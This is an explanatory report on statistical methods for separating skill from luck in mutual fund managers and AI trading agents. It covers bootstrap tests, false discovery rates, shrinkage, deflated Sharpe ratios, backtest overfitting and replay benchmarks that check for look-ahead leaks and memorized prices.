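The first simulations included no skilled funds. When each fund's returns were reshuffled separately, a test with a nominal 5% error rate falsely detected skill in at least one fund in 8.5% to 23.2% of cases. The rate was lowest for the best fund's t-statistic and highest for the 90th percentile. Over the longer period from 1984 to 2018, the false alarm rate at a nominal 10% level reached about 40% for some percentiles.

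They then gave 5% of the funds an information ratio of 0.75, or an alpha of about 4.5% a year. The table gives results at the 10% level for simulated five-year histories based on 1984 to 1988. The ranges cover seven statistics, from the best fund's t-statistic down to the 90th percentile.

| Months drawn | Minimum record | False alarms with no skilled funds | Detections with 5% skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
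| Separately for each fund | 60 months | 14–28% | 34–42% |
| Together for all funds | 8 months | 3–8% | 6–15% |
| Together for all funds | 60 months | 9% | 15–22% |

Fama and French's original version, in the middle row, had at most 15% power, barely above its intended 10% false-alarm rate. Harvey and Liu traced the problem to short records. Each simulation run draws the same dates for every fund, so a fund with 23 months of returns may get anywhere from 11 to about 42 months. With 11 months and five coefficients to estimate, extreme t-statistics are common. They fill the top ranks of the simulated results, so real funds need higher t-statistics to stand out. Runs with too many months don't offset runs with too few, though Fama and French had expected them to, because going from 24 months to 12 makes extreme t-statistics much more likely, while going from 24 to 36 hardly changes their distribution.

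Harvey and Liu recommend drawing months for all funds together and handling short records in one of two ways. Researchers can require at least 60 months, as in the last row, which keeps false alarms close to the intended rate but excludes 1,163 of the 4,007 funds in their data. Or they can keep every fund with at least 12 months and drop implausible t-statistics from each run. A t-statistic counts as implausible if it falls outside the middle half of the results that the fund's own months produce by more than twice the width of that middle half. This removes only about 15 of 2,876 funds per run.

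Even the corrected test misses most of the skilled funds planted in simulations. In the simulated histories with full 60-month records, there were about seven skilled funds and 133 unskilled ones. The highest t-statistic among the skilled funds averaged 2.94, only slightly above the 2.65 average for the luckiest unskilled fund, and the fund with the highest estimated alpha was usually unskilled. When Harvey and Liu gave a tenth of the funds an information ratio of 1, the highest power they found was only 66%.

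This seems to contradict Fama and French, who say that their simulations have good power because they include so many funds. But they were estimating how much skill varies across funds, assuming every fund has some, good or bad. Detecting a few skilled managers among many unskilled ones is much harder, so the original test's failure to find them after costs is weak evidence that they don't exist. Harvey and Liu applied the corrected methods to real funds and concluded that the evidence for outperformance lies between the findings of the two earlier papers. A few managers probably did more than cover their costs, especially in the earlier decades, but it is hard to reconcile a large group of such managers with how poorly most funds did after costs.

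### When skilled managers have no alpha

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that an alpha of zero after fees doesn't show a lack of skill. *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2021) summarises their model as one in which managers are skilled but find it harder to earn high returns as their funds grow. In the model, investors move money into funds that have done well until all funds have the same expected return.

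A hypothetical manager charges a 1% fee and can earn $10 million a year from mispriced shares, however much money she manages. With $200 million, her alpha is 5% before the fee and 4% after it. Investors notice and add money until the fund reaches $1 billion, when her alpha is 1% before the fee and zero after it. She still earns $10 million from mispriced shares, but all of it now goes to her in fees. A second manager, charging the same fee but able to earn only $1 million a year from mispricing, has the same alphas with a fund of $100 million, although the first manager finds ten times as much mispricing.

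For this reason, Berk and Jules van Binsbergen proposed in 2015 measuring skill in dollars, by multiplying a fund's return above the benchmark before fees by the fund's size. In a related calculation after costs, Kosowski and colleagues estimated that skilled managers generated about $1.2 billion a year for investors beyond what luck would explain, and that underperforming funds destroyed at least $1.5 billion.

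The objection is right about what an alpha of zero means, but Fama and French measured a lower one. The model predicts zero after costs for funds as a whole, and they found about −0.8% to −1.0% a year, with t-statistics of −2.5 and −3.0. Their evidence on size is mixed. The best large funds did less well than the best funds in the full sample, as the model implies. But if investors were removing money from unskilled managers, the worst large funds should also have done better than the worst funds in the full sample, and they didn't. So Berk and Green's argument may well apply to a large fund that just matches its benchmark, but it can't explain why so many funds stay below theirs.

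An AI agent that trades a small account hasn't been through this process. Its alpha may fall once thousands of users copy its trades, even if its decisions are as good as before.

### From thousands of funds to a few agents

The factor regression works for an AI agent just as it does for a fund. The bootstrap also works in principle, but it needs many long records to detect differences in skill.

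By Cochrane's figures, skill made the variance of the funds' t-statistics about 25% larger than luck alone would have. If funds are independent and their t-statistics roughly normal, a variance measured across 3,156 funds has a standard error of about 2.5%, so a 25% excess is easy to detect. Across 20 agents the standard error is 32%, and the same excess would be too small to detect. An evaluator would need about 130 independent agents for it to reach two standard errors.

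Differences in skill are much harder to detect in short records, because skill adds less to a t-statistic over less time. The funds in Fama and French's sample had an average record of 112 months. If agents differed in skill as much as funds do but had traded for only six months, the excess would be about 1.4%, and detecting it would take more than 40,000 agents. AI agents may differ more than professional fund managers do, since some agents are bad at the task, and larger differences are easier to detect.

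Agents are also likely to be less independent than funds. Many run on the same few language models and read the same news, so they may buy the same shares at the same time. If their unexplained returns have a correlation of 0.3, then 20 agents provide only as much evidence about the group's average alpha as three independent ones. Reshuffling each agent separately would ignore this correlation and produce false alarms, so evaluators should draw the same dates for all agents in each reshuffle.

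Harvey and Liu advise researchers with other kinds of data to run their own simulations before choosing a cut-off for implausible t-statistics. Evaluators of AI agents can go further and give one agent real skill. For example, in a replay of past markets, they could show one agent the next day's price before one in every 20 trades, then check whether their test can tell that agent from the rest.

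## Picking out the skilled few without being fooled by the lucky

The bootstrap tests whether any fund in a group is skilled. Harvey and Liu point out that how many are skilled is a separate question. An investor choosing between agents needs to go further and identify which ones are skilled. The best record isn't enough to identify them, because the top agent in a large group has usually had good luck, whether or not it is skilled.

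### The best of many unskilled agents

An unskilled agent's t-statistic varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. It exceeds 2 only about 2% of the time, but a large group of unskilled agents will nearly always include at least one whose t-statistic is above 2.

| Unskilled agents | Average of the best t-statistic | Chance that at least one exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
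| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost 100% |

The best result grows slowly with the number of agents, because extreme values of a normal curve quickly become rare. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 only doubles it. The table also assumes that the agents' luck is independent. If every pair of t-statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 averages about 1.8 instead of 2.5. But a period that suits one agent then suits most of them, so many can pass together.

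The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of agents. To keep the chance of any false winner among 1,000 agents below 5%, each agent has to pass a test with an error rate of 0.005%, which requires a t-statistic of 3.89. Few skilled agents reach that threshold. If an agent's record is long enough to give it an 80% chance of passing the ordinary one-sided test, which requires a t-statistic of 1.645, its chance of reaching 3.89 is only 8%.

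### Counting false winners

An evaluator who plans to back several agents can usually tolerate a few lucky ones. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of agents declared skilled that are only lucky. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are skilled, and each has the 80% chance of passing just described. At a threshold of 1.645, 40 skilled agents pass. About 47 of the 950 unskilled agents (5%) also pass, so more than half of those that pass are only lucky.

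| Threshold for the t-statistic | Skilled agents that pass (of 50) | Unskilled agents that pass (of 950) | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| 2.33 | 28 | 9.5 | 25% |
| 3.09 | 14 | 0.95 | 6.5% |
| 3.89 | 4 | 0.05 | 1% |

If π₀ is the share of unskilled agents and a is the test's error rate, the last column is

π₀ × a / (π₀ × a + (1 − π₀) × power).

A test with low power misses skilled agents, so a larger share of those that pass are merely lucky. If the 50 skilled agents had an information ratio of 0.5 and one-year records, only about six would pass the 1.645 threshold, alongside the same 47 or so unskilled ones. The false discovery rate would be 88%, even though only 5% of unskilled agents would still be expected to pass. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd describe confusing these two rates as a common error in judging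 investments.

In practice nobody knows how many agents are skilled. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced a method that doesn't require this number. It uses each agent's p-value, the chance that an agent without skill would do at least as well. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and picks a tolerable false discovery rate, say 10%. With 1,000 agents, the limit is then 0.01% for the first p-value, 0.02% for the second, and so on. The evaluator finds the last p-value below its limit and declares the agent it belongs to, and all those before it, skilled. In the example above, about 19 agents would typically pass, 17 of them skilled. The other 33 skilled agents would go undetected.

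### How many funds were lucky

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, used a related method to estimate how many US share funds were skilled. They divided funds into three groups by their true alpha after costs. Skilled funds have a positive alpha, zero-alpha funds earn just enough to cover their costs, and unskilled funds have a negative alpha. The manager of an unskilled fund may still choose shares well, but not well enough to cover the fees.

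They estimated how many funds were lucky by looking at the funds with unremarkable results. Each fund's p-value is two-sided, so it is small for very bad records as well as very good ones. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 40% of them should lie above 0.6. Skilled and unskilled funds should have p-values near zero. If 30% of all funds have p-values above 0.6, then zero-alpha funds make up 30/40, or 75%, of the total.

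In the example that Barras and colleagues give, 5.6% of funds look significantly good in a two-sided test at the 10% level. But 5% of the zero-alpha funds, or 3.75% of all funds, will look significantly good by chance. Subtracting these lucky funds leaves 1.85% of all funds as skilled.

They applied the method to 2,076 funds from 1975 to 2006 and estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% were unskilled and 0.6% were skilled. The skilled share, about a dozen funds, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Before expenses but after trading costs, 9.6% of funds had a positive alpha. The estimated skilled share was 14.4% using the data available in early 1990, and it fell steadily as later years were added.

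A good estimate of the share of skilled funds doesn't identify which funds they are. Barras and colleagues compare two imaginary populations, each with 2% skilled funds. In one, the skilled funds have an alpha of 3.8% a year and an average t-statistic of 3. An investor who buys every fund with a t-statistic above 1.96 gets about equal numbers of skilled and lucky funds, and earns 1.8% a year. In the other, the skilled funds have half that alpha, so fewer of them exceed 1.96, and an investor using the same rule earns only 0.45% a year.

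### Skilled funds that look average

*Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) objects that the method counts many funds with real alphas as zero-alpha because their p-values are high.

Their rough calculation starts with a typical fund, whose returns have a standard deviation of 5% a month, with the factors explaining 80% of the variance. Over 384 months, the longest record in the data, the standard error of its alpha is about 1.4% a year. If its true alpha is 2%, its p-value will exceed 0.5 about 20% of the time. A zero-alpha fund has a p-value that high 50% of the time, so the method counts 20/50, or 40%, of funds with a 2% alpha as zero-alpha. Most records are much shorter. With realistic lengths, averaging 180 months, the method misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of 2% above or below zero, and 90% of those with alphas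 of 1%.

Adding more funds doesn't help, because each new fund has the same problem. Longer records help, but when Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou simulated alphas of 1%, even 200 years of data were not enough. They also found an inconsistency in the original results. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have a positive alpha before expenses, but the method found about 10%.

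The original team replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2020). They reproduced these results but argued that reasonable changes to the simulation's settings made the bias much smaller. With data extended to 2018, the method misclassified 32% of funds with an alpha of 2%, about half the critics' figure. The team agreed that anyone using the method in finance should first check how it performs on data like their own, especially when the sample is small.

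The share of zero-alpha funds is therefore probably well below 75%. In one simulation that the critics considered consistent with real funds, 9% had zero alpha, 78% had negative alpha and only 13% had positive alpha, so most of the funds that the method misses would have negative alpha.

The objection is more serious for AI agents, which have much shorter records. By the same arithmetic, if agents had an information ratio of 0.5 and one year of results, the method would count about 90% of them as unskilled. Extra information about each agent could help. *Mutual funds conditional performance free of data snooping bias* describes a test that also uses a characteristic of each fund. In simulations, the test detects more truly good funds when that characteristic is informative.

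### Do past winners win again?

A simpler check is to pick the winners from one period and see how they do in the next. Their lead should last, at least for a while, if it came from skill rather than luck. In 1997 Mark Carhart, who added momentum to the factor regression, ranked funds by their returns over the past year and followed them. Past winners tended to stay ahead, but momentum in the shares they held and differences in costs explained almost all of their lead. The main exception was the worst funds, which kept doing worse than momentum and costs could explain.

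Barras and colleagues found somewhat more persistence by choosing more carefully. At the start of each year from 1980 to 2006, they picked funds with high t-statistics, raising the threshold in years when they estimated that more of the top funds were lucky. The resulting portfolio had a statistically significant alpha of 1.45% a year after costs and did better than portfolios that always bought the top tenth of funds. So past records contained some usable information about skill, but an investor had to filter out a good deal of luck to benefit from it.

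A winner that stops winning may still have been skilled. Among the funds that attracted the most new money, the estimated share of skilled funds was 18% over the five years up to the inflow and 2.4% over the next five. Some were probably just lucky, but the pattern also fits Berk and Green's argument that skilled managers' excess returns shrink as their funds grow.

For an AI agent, the developer has to freeze the model, prompt and settings before the second period starts. If the evaluator then tests only the agent that won the first period, the ordinary threshold of about 2 applies, however many agents it beat, because its luck in the first period doesn't carry over. Retesting all the agents would bring back the original problem. The evaluator should also compare alphas instead of raw returns, since a rising market can raise the same agent's returns in both periods.

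### Shrinking each estimate

Persistence also shows how far to trust a single estimate. If skill stays constant, an agent that was 10 points above average in the first period will, on average, keep only a fraction of that lead in the next. For the online poker players described earlier, the fraction was about one sixth.

*Shrinkage* applies such a fraction in advance. It moves each agent's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the record is noisier:

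shrunken estimate = m + B × (x − m), with B = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here x is the agent's own estimate, s is the standard error of that estimate, and m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of true skill in the group.

Suppose an agent has traded for three years and has an estimated alpha of 8% a year. If its returns are as noisy as a typical fund's, the standard error is about 4.5%. For the group, we can use Christopher Jones and Jay Shanken's estimate for mutual funds, cited by Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, of an average alpha of about −0.8% with a standard deviation of about 2%. Then B is 4/(4 + 20), or one sixth, and the shrunken estimate is −0.8 + 8.8/6, or about 0.7% a year. The agent's t-statistic of 1.8 would pass a one-sided test, but if true alphas are normally distributed, the chance that this agent's is above zero is only 64%.

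Shrinkage can also change how the agents rank. A second agent has an estimated alpha of only 4%, but measured over ten years. Its standard error is 2.4% and its shrunken estimate is 1.1%, which moves it ahead of the first agent.

If m and τ are right, each estimate already allows for luck, so the evaluator doesn't need a further correction for picking the best of many agents. But the right values may be hard to find. Mutual funds may be a poor guide to AI agents, and an evaluator with only a dozen agents can't estimate the spread of their skill precisely. The formula also assumes that skill is normally distributed. If most agents have no skill and a few are excellent, it will pull the estimates for the excellent ones down too far.

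### One developer, many versions

All this assumes the evaluator can see every agent. But a developer may try five prompts on four models with five settings each and publish only the best of the 100 versions. The published record then looks like that of the only agent tested, because nobody else saw the other 99.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how few strategies a developer has to try before one looks good by luck. They studied *backtests*, which run a strategy on past data to see what it would have earned. If ten strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best of them will show an average ratio of 1.57 on one year of data. More data reduces the problem, because the expected best ratio is divided by the square root of the number of years. On five years of data, a developer who tries 45 independent strategies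 with no skill can still expect the best one to show a yearly ratio of 1.

Holding back some data for a final test is a partial remedy. Bailey and colleagues note that this doesn't account for how many strategies the developer tried, and that the test is hard to trust when the developer could see the held-back data. They praise David Leinweber and his co-author Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results on new data six months later.

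An evaluator can't tell from the statistics of published results how much searching produced them. Suppose 20 developers each publish a backtest with a t-statistic of about 2.5. The published numbers would look much the same whether each developer tried one skilled agent or picked the best of 100 unskilled ones. López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, prove that nobody can determine the false discovery rate from such statistics alone when the results come from search and selection. The evaluator therefore needs a log of the failed attempts.

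### The deflated Sharpe ratio

With such a log, an evaluator can compare the winner with what the search would have produced by luck. Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a measure that does this in two steps. The first is to calculate the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled versions would show on average:

SR₀ = d × [0.423 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))].

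Here d is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the versions, e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The part in square brackets is about 1.57 for ten versions and 2.53 for 100.

The second step replaces zero with SR₀ as the ratio that the winner has to beat. If Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below a given value, the deflated Sharpe ratio is

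DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √V),

where T is the number of returns and V is the same correction for lopsided and extreme returns as in the formula for the minimum track record.

Suppose the developer ran the 100 versions on 60 months of past prices. The best version has normally distributed returns and a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 a month, or 1.39 a year. If it were the only version tested, the threshold would be zero and it would score 99.8%. But the 100 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.129, which is what luck alone would produce over 60 months, so the threshold SR₀ is 0.129 × 2.53, or 0.327. The best version exceeds this by only 0.073, and its deflated Sharpe ratio is 71%, well below the usual 95% cutoff.

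This result depends heavily on how N is counted. Versions that differ by a few words in the prompt may make nearly the same trades. If the 100 versions are ten groups of near-copies, with the same spread between groups, N is 10 and the score rises to 93%. The evaluator therefore needs both the number of versions and every version's returns, so that similar versions can be grouped.

The deflated score can't give the probability that an agent is skilled, because its formula includes no estimate of how common skill is, although the course notes *Backtesting and Validation* describe it as a "selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill". Requiring a score of 95% is also stricter than limiting false alarms to 5%. The best of 100 independent unskilled versions would reach a monthly ratio of 0.40 about 14% of the time. Reducing such false alarms to 5% would take a yearly ratio of 1.55, whereas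 a deflated score of 95% takes 1.93. An agent that fails may therefore still be skilled, but passing is good evidence of skill if the evaluator has honestly counted the versions tried.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, López de Prado and others also devised a test of the search itself, which measures how often the version that does best on one part of the data does poorly on the rest. The evaluator cuts the history into an even number of blocks, uses half of the blocks to pick the best version, and then ranks that version among all the versions on the remaining blocks. The evaluator repeats this for every possible way of dividing the blocks in half. The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of divisions in which the chosen version ranks in the bottom half of the versions.

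A small example has four versions of an agent and four quarters. The table shows the return in each quarter, in per cent.

| Version | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| C | −3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 5 | −4 | 0 |

Version A has the highest total, so a developer would probably publish it. There are six ways to choose two of the four quarters. A wins on the three pairs that include the first quarter, but each time it comes third or last in the other two quarters. Version C wins on the second and third quarters and on the second and fourth, but does badly in the remaining quarters. Only the third and fourth quarters lead to a good choice, version B, which comes second in the first half of the year. Picking the winner fails in five cases out of six, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 83%.

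Real tests use more blocks, and 16 blocks can be split into halves in 12,870 ways. They usually rank versions by Sharpe ratio. If the versions are equally good, the result should be around 50% or higher, since a version that got more than its share of the good months in one half has fewer left for the other. If one version is clearly better throughout, the result is close to zero. *Backtesting and Validation* teaches students to reject a strategy when the probability exceeds 5%, a threshold it credits to Bailey and co-authors.

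Passing this test shows only that the search reliably finds one of the developer's better versions. Every version might lose money, or they might all have benefited from the same rising market, so the winner still has to beat a benchmark.

### Ranks on a leaderboard

A public leaderboard has the same problem, since the agent in first place is the best of many. López de Prado and colleagues list errors people make with Sharpe ratios, and the first is reporting an estimate without its statistical significance. Ranking agents from 1 to 20 by return, without showing how uncertain the ranks are, is the same error. If the returns are not adjusted for risk, the ranking also favours agents that take large risks.

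Adding an error bar to each agent's score is of limited help in ranking them, because ranks depend on the differences between agents, and the error in a difference also depends on how correlated their results are. Suppose two agents' alphas each have a standard error of 4 points, and one leads by 6. The lead has a t-statistic of only 1.1 if their results are independent, but 2.4 if the results have a correlation of 0.8. The error bars are the same in both cases, so the leaderboard's operator should test the differences directly, as when comparing two versions of one agent run side by side.

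These tests then give a range of ranks for each agent. An agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of agents minus the number significantly worse. Suppose there are five agents, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 4 points. There are ten pairs, so the operator tests each at the 0.5% level to keep the chance of any false difference below 5%. Two agents then have to be at least 11.2 points apart to count as significantly different.

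| Place | Estimated alpha (% a year) | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1–4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1–5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2–5 |
| 5 | −4 | 3–5 |

The third-place agent's true rank could be anywhere from first to last, and even the leader's could be as low as third. With 20 agents there are 190 pairs to compare, so the threshold for each t-statistic rises to about 3.65 and the ranges of possible ranks become wider.

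A reader who has to choose one agent will do better with shrunken estimates than with raw ones, so the leaderboard should sort by the shrunken estimates and show the length of each agent's record. It should also state how many versions each developer tried and keep showing the results of withdrawn agents. Otherwise a developer can enter 20 versions, delete the 19 that did worst, and make the luckiest one look like a single good attempt.

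## AI trading agents tested on replayed markets

Comparing many versions of an agent over the same days is only practical with a replay, or backtest. A program feeds the agent the prices and news of a past period one day at a time and fills its orders at that day's prices. The evaluator can then repeat the period with a different model, a different seed, or one line of the prompt changed.

An agent can also look skilled in a replay because it has information about the future that it wouldn't have in a live market. The language model's training data may cover the replayed period, and a badly built replay may include headlines before they were published. More runs don't fix either problem, because this information can inflate the agent's results in every run.

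### News that arrives too early

Jackson Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rally from January to November 2026. An agent starts with $100,000 and may hold up to ten stocks from a list of 56 large companies. It cannot borrow money or sell stocks short. After the market closes on every fifth trading day, the model receives a prompt with price indicators, its current holdings and up to three recent headlines per stock, and returns a list of orders. The orders are filled at the next opening price, and trading costs are deducted. Wang tested six models in 91 runs. They ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

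Many backtests match news to prices by date alone, which can let a simulated trader buy at a price from before the news came out. Companies often publish their earnings after the market closes at 4 p.m., so a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with the 4 p.m. price. Wang measured the effect with a fixed rule that buys for a day after good earnings news and bets on a fall after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. It lost 0.07% per trade when the replay withheld each headline until the minute it was published and the rule traded at the next open. The difference came from trades on 178 headlines published after the close, which seemed to earn 1.03% each when matched by date.

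The AI agents did not gain from the same mistake. In 18 pairs of runs, agents that saw the evening's headlines before deciding finished 1.4 percentage points behind those that didn't (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9). Their orders still filled at the next open, when prices already reflected the news. Seeing headlines early helps most when the replay also lets the agent trade at the price from before the news.

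Wang's software checks for other leaks by replaying the model's recorded replies in copies of the market where random values replace every price and headline after a chosen day. If anything the model saw up to that day changes, later information had reached the prompt. Wang tested this check by planting four kinds of leak, such as the next day's return, in 12 recorded runs. When the chosen days were fixed points in the period, the check missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run, because the agent made no decisions on any of those days. It caught all 48 leaks after Wang switched to days when the agent did make decisions.

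Such checks can't detect hindsight in the choice of stocks. Wang's 56 companies are among today's largest, so they have done well. Equal holdings of all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. An agent that picked stocks at random from this list and stayed fully invested would usually have beaten the index that year.

### What the model remembers

All six models were trained on text from after 2022, so any of them might have memorized market moves from the two earlier periods. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For moves after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, not distinguishable from zero.

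Wang also ran nearly every test both with real names and "blind". Blind runs replace company names with aliases and dates with day numbers, and rescale prices so that each stock starts at 100. Across 43 pairs, the named runs returned 1.3 points more on average, but their beta was also 0.21 higher. The agents took on more market exposure when they knew the names, but didn't pick better stocks. Luna's forecasts of single stocks didn't improve with the names either, so it showed no sign of using its memory in this task.

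*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of company names from that of dates. Its benchmark, KTD-Fin, replays trading in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, with names, dates, both or neither hidden. The agents see only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, so anything they write about a company's business must come from memory. With names visible, the model Step-3.5-Flash called one purchase a "liquor leader" and another a "defensive utility". With both names and dates hidden, it wrote only about rankings, price moves and volatility. It still described companies' industries when only the dates were hidden, so names mattered more than dates. When given only a list of stocks, the model traded if the names were real and otherwise kept its cash.

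Masking works only if the model can't guess the hidden stock and date. Zhu and colleagues showed the masked data to ten models and asked them to identify both. The best model included the right stock among five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the stock and the date, to within seven trading days, in more than 1.5% of cases.

The masking changed Step-3.5-Flash's explanations far more than its returns. When the model could use research tools, its median return was −2.11% with everything visible and −1.83% with everything hidden. Wang's paired runs gave a similar result. Memory clearly affects the agents' decisions, but neither study found that it improved these models' returns.

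### Returns without alpha

In the rising market of 2026, the six models' blind runs averaged between −0.6% and 8.1%, against 12.1% for the S&P 500 fund. In 2022 all six beat the fund, which lost 18.6%, and two of them made a small profit. They did this mostly by keeping money out of the market, with an average of 44% in stocks, but an evaluator who looked only at 2022 might have called them skilled. Their timing in 2020 was poor. On average they had 69% in stocks at the peak in February, 14% at the low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A mechanical trend-following rule, trading the same stocks at the same costs, made more than any model's average in 2020 and 2026.

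Wang fitted a four-factor regression to each run, like those used for mutual funds but with a growth factor in place of the value factor. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 alphas was significant, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value. If the runs were independent, this would be surprisingly low, since luck alone should push about four of 91 t-statistics beyond ±2. But the runs shared three market histories, and many also shared a model. If they are equivalent to only 18 independent records, one for each model and period, the chance that none exceeds 1.79 is about 25%.

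A single run could hardly have revealed skill anyway. Its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent would need a true alpha of 2.487 × 7.2, or about 18% a year, for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test. By Fama and French's estimate, only about one mutual fund in 20 has a true alpha above 2% a year before expenses. To detect 2% in a trading agent with the same standard error, an evaluator would need

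(2.487 × 7.2 / 2)² ≈ 80 years.

Even a true alpha of 5% would take 13 years.

Pooling the runs gives a more precise estimate of average alpha, −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to just above zero. Wang calculated this interval by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period. That allows for repeated runs of one model, but it treats six models trading the same stocks in the same year as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The evidence still suggests a lack of stock-picking skill.

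### The same agent, twice

GPT-5.6 Luna traded the 2026 period blind six times, and its returns ranged from 1.5% to 16.1%. The worst and best runs used the same seed, which in this benchmark fixes the aliases but not the model's random choice of words. Wang had also made small changes to the code between those two runs. The best run beat the market and had an estimated alpha of 11.1% a year, with a t-statistic of 1.7, so a developer who published only that run would seem to have a promising agent.

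Across all models and periods, repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by 5.4 points on average, about the same as the 5.2-point gap between different seeds. Nearly all of this noise therefore seems to come from the model itself. If returns are roughly normal, a gap of 5.2 points means that returns from single runs have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. To detect a true difference of 3 points between two models, an evaluator would need about 30 runs of each, and the result would apply only to that stretch of history.

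Even the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models of 2026 is weak evidence of a difference in skill. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only one blind run and the worst had three, so the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. That figure doesn't account for comparing the best and worst of six models, which makes a large gap more likely by chance.

Developers can try to remove the noise by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which is supposed to make it always choose the most likely next word. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) found in *AlphaForgeBench* that models at this setting still made completely different sequences of trades on the same data. They therefore have the model write a trading program, which makes the same trades every time it runs on the same prices. The scores are steadier, but they measure how well the model designs a strategy, and a strategy can still score well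 by luck in the period chosen for the test.

### Comparing each choice with a random one

A year of trading produces one return but many decisions, and Wang's agents made 9,101 purchases and sales. Wang compared each run with 1,000 versions that replaced the stock in every decision with a random one from the same sector. If an agent buys a technology share just before the whole sector rises, its random replacements rise too, and the agent gets no credit for the sector's rise. The replacements also come from the same list of 56 successful companies, so the advantage of choosing that list in hindsight largely cancels out.

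Without skill, a run should rank at the 50th percentile of its random versions on average, and Wang's runs averaged 54. That average would have a standard error of about 3 even if all 91 runs were independent, so luck could easily explain the difference. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected at each end by chance. When Wang replaced every holding in the agents' portfolios instead of single trades, the average rank was 48.

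The stocks that agents bought beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.18% over the next five days, which is not statistically significant. The stocks they sold beat it by 0.32%, with a t-statistic of 2.2, so the sales may have done some harm. Over all decisions, the average gain relative to the fund was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. This test is more precise than the return of a single run, but it still could not detect an alpha of 2% a year, which is only about 0.04% per five trading days.

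The software saves every prompt, so Wang could also examine what information the agents traded on. The five models that traded regularly all favoured stocks with good news, but a stock's news score had almost no correlation (0.004) with its return over the following week. Wang then tested two of the models with altered news. Removing the headlines changed their returns by −0.3 points on average (interval −3.4 to +2.7), and substituting other companies' headlines changed returns by −2.2 points (interval −5.3 to +1.1). Given these intervals, news could have been worth a few points a year, but there is no sign that it was.

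Replays measure an agent's behaviour much more precisely than its profit. When one line in the prompt asked for 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets, the proportion of Luna's portfolio in stocks dropped by 30 percentage points, and it fell in all six pairs of runs. None of the prompt changes in that experiment had a measurable effect on returns.

All this evidence comes from agents that made weekly trading decisions about large US companies, which many investors follow closely. The agents used one general prompt and public news, and had no tools. Each Claude model ran with only one seed per period, and none of the six models was among the largest available.

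### Ten larger models in China

Zhu and colleagues tested ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models could choose what to look up with six research tools and make new trading decisions every day. They traded in a replayed market from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Five of the ten beat the CSI 300 index, which rose 36.9%.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a regression across all available stocks on each day. It divides each stock's return into a part common to all of them, a part due to nine styles such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder. An agent's selection score is the sum of the remainders of the stocks it held, weighted by the size of each holding. Since the remainders average about zero across the market, random picks would score about zero. The table shows six of the ten agents. Its last three columns are averages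 over the repeated runs, while the headline return comes from the median run, so the columns don't add up to the headline return.

| Agent | Headline return (%) | Common | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
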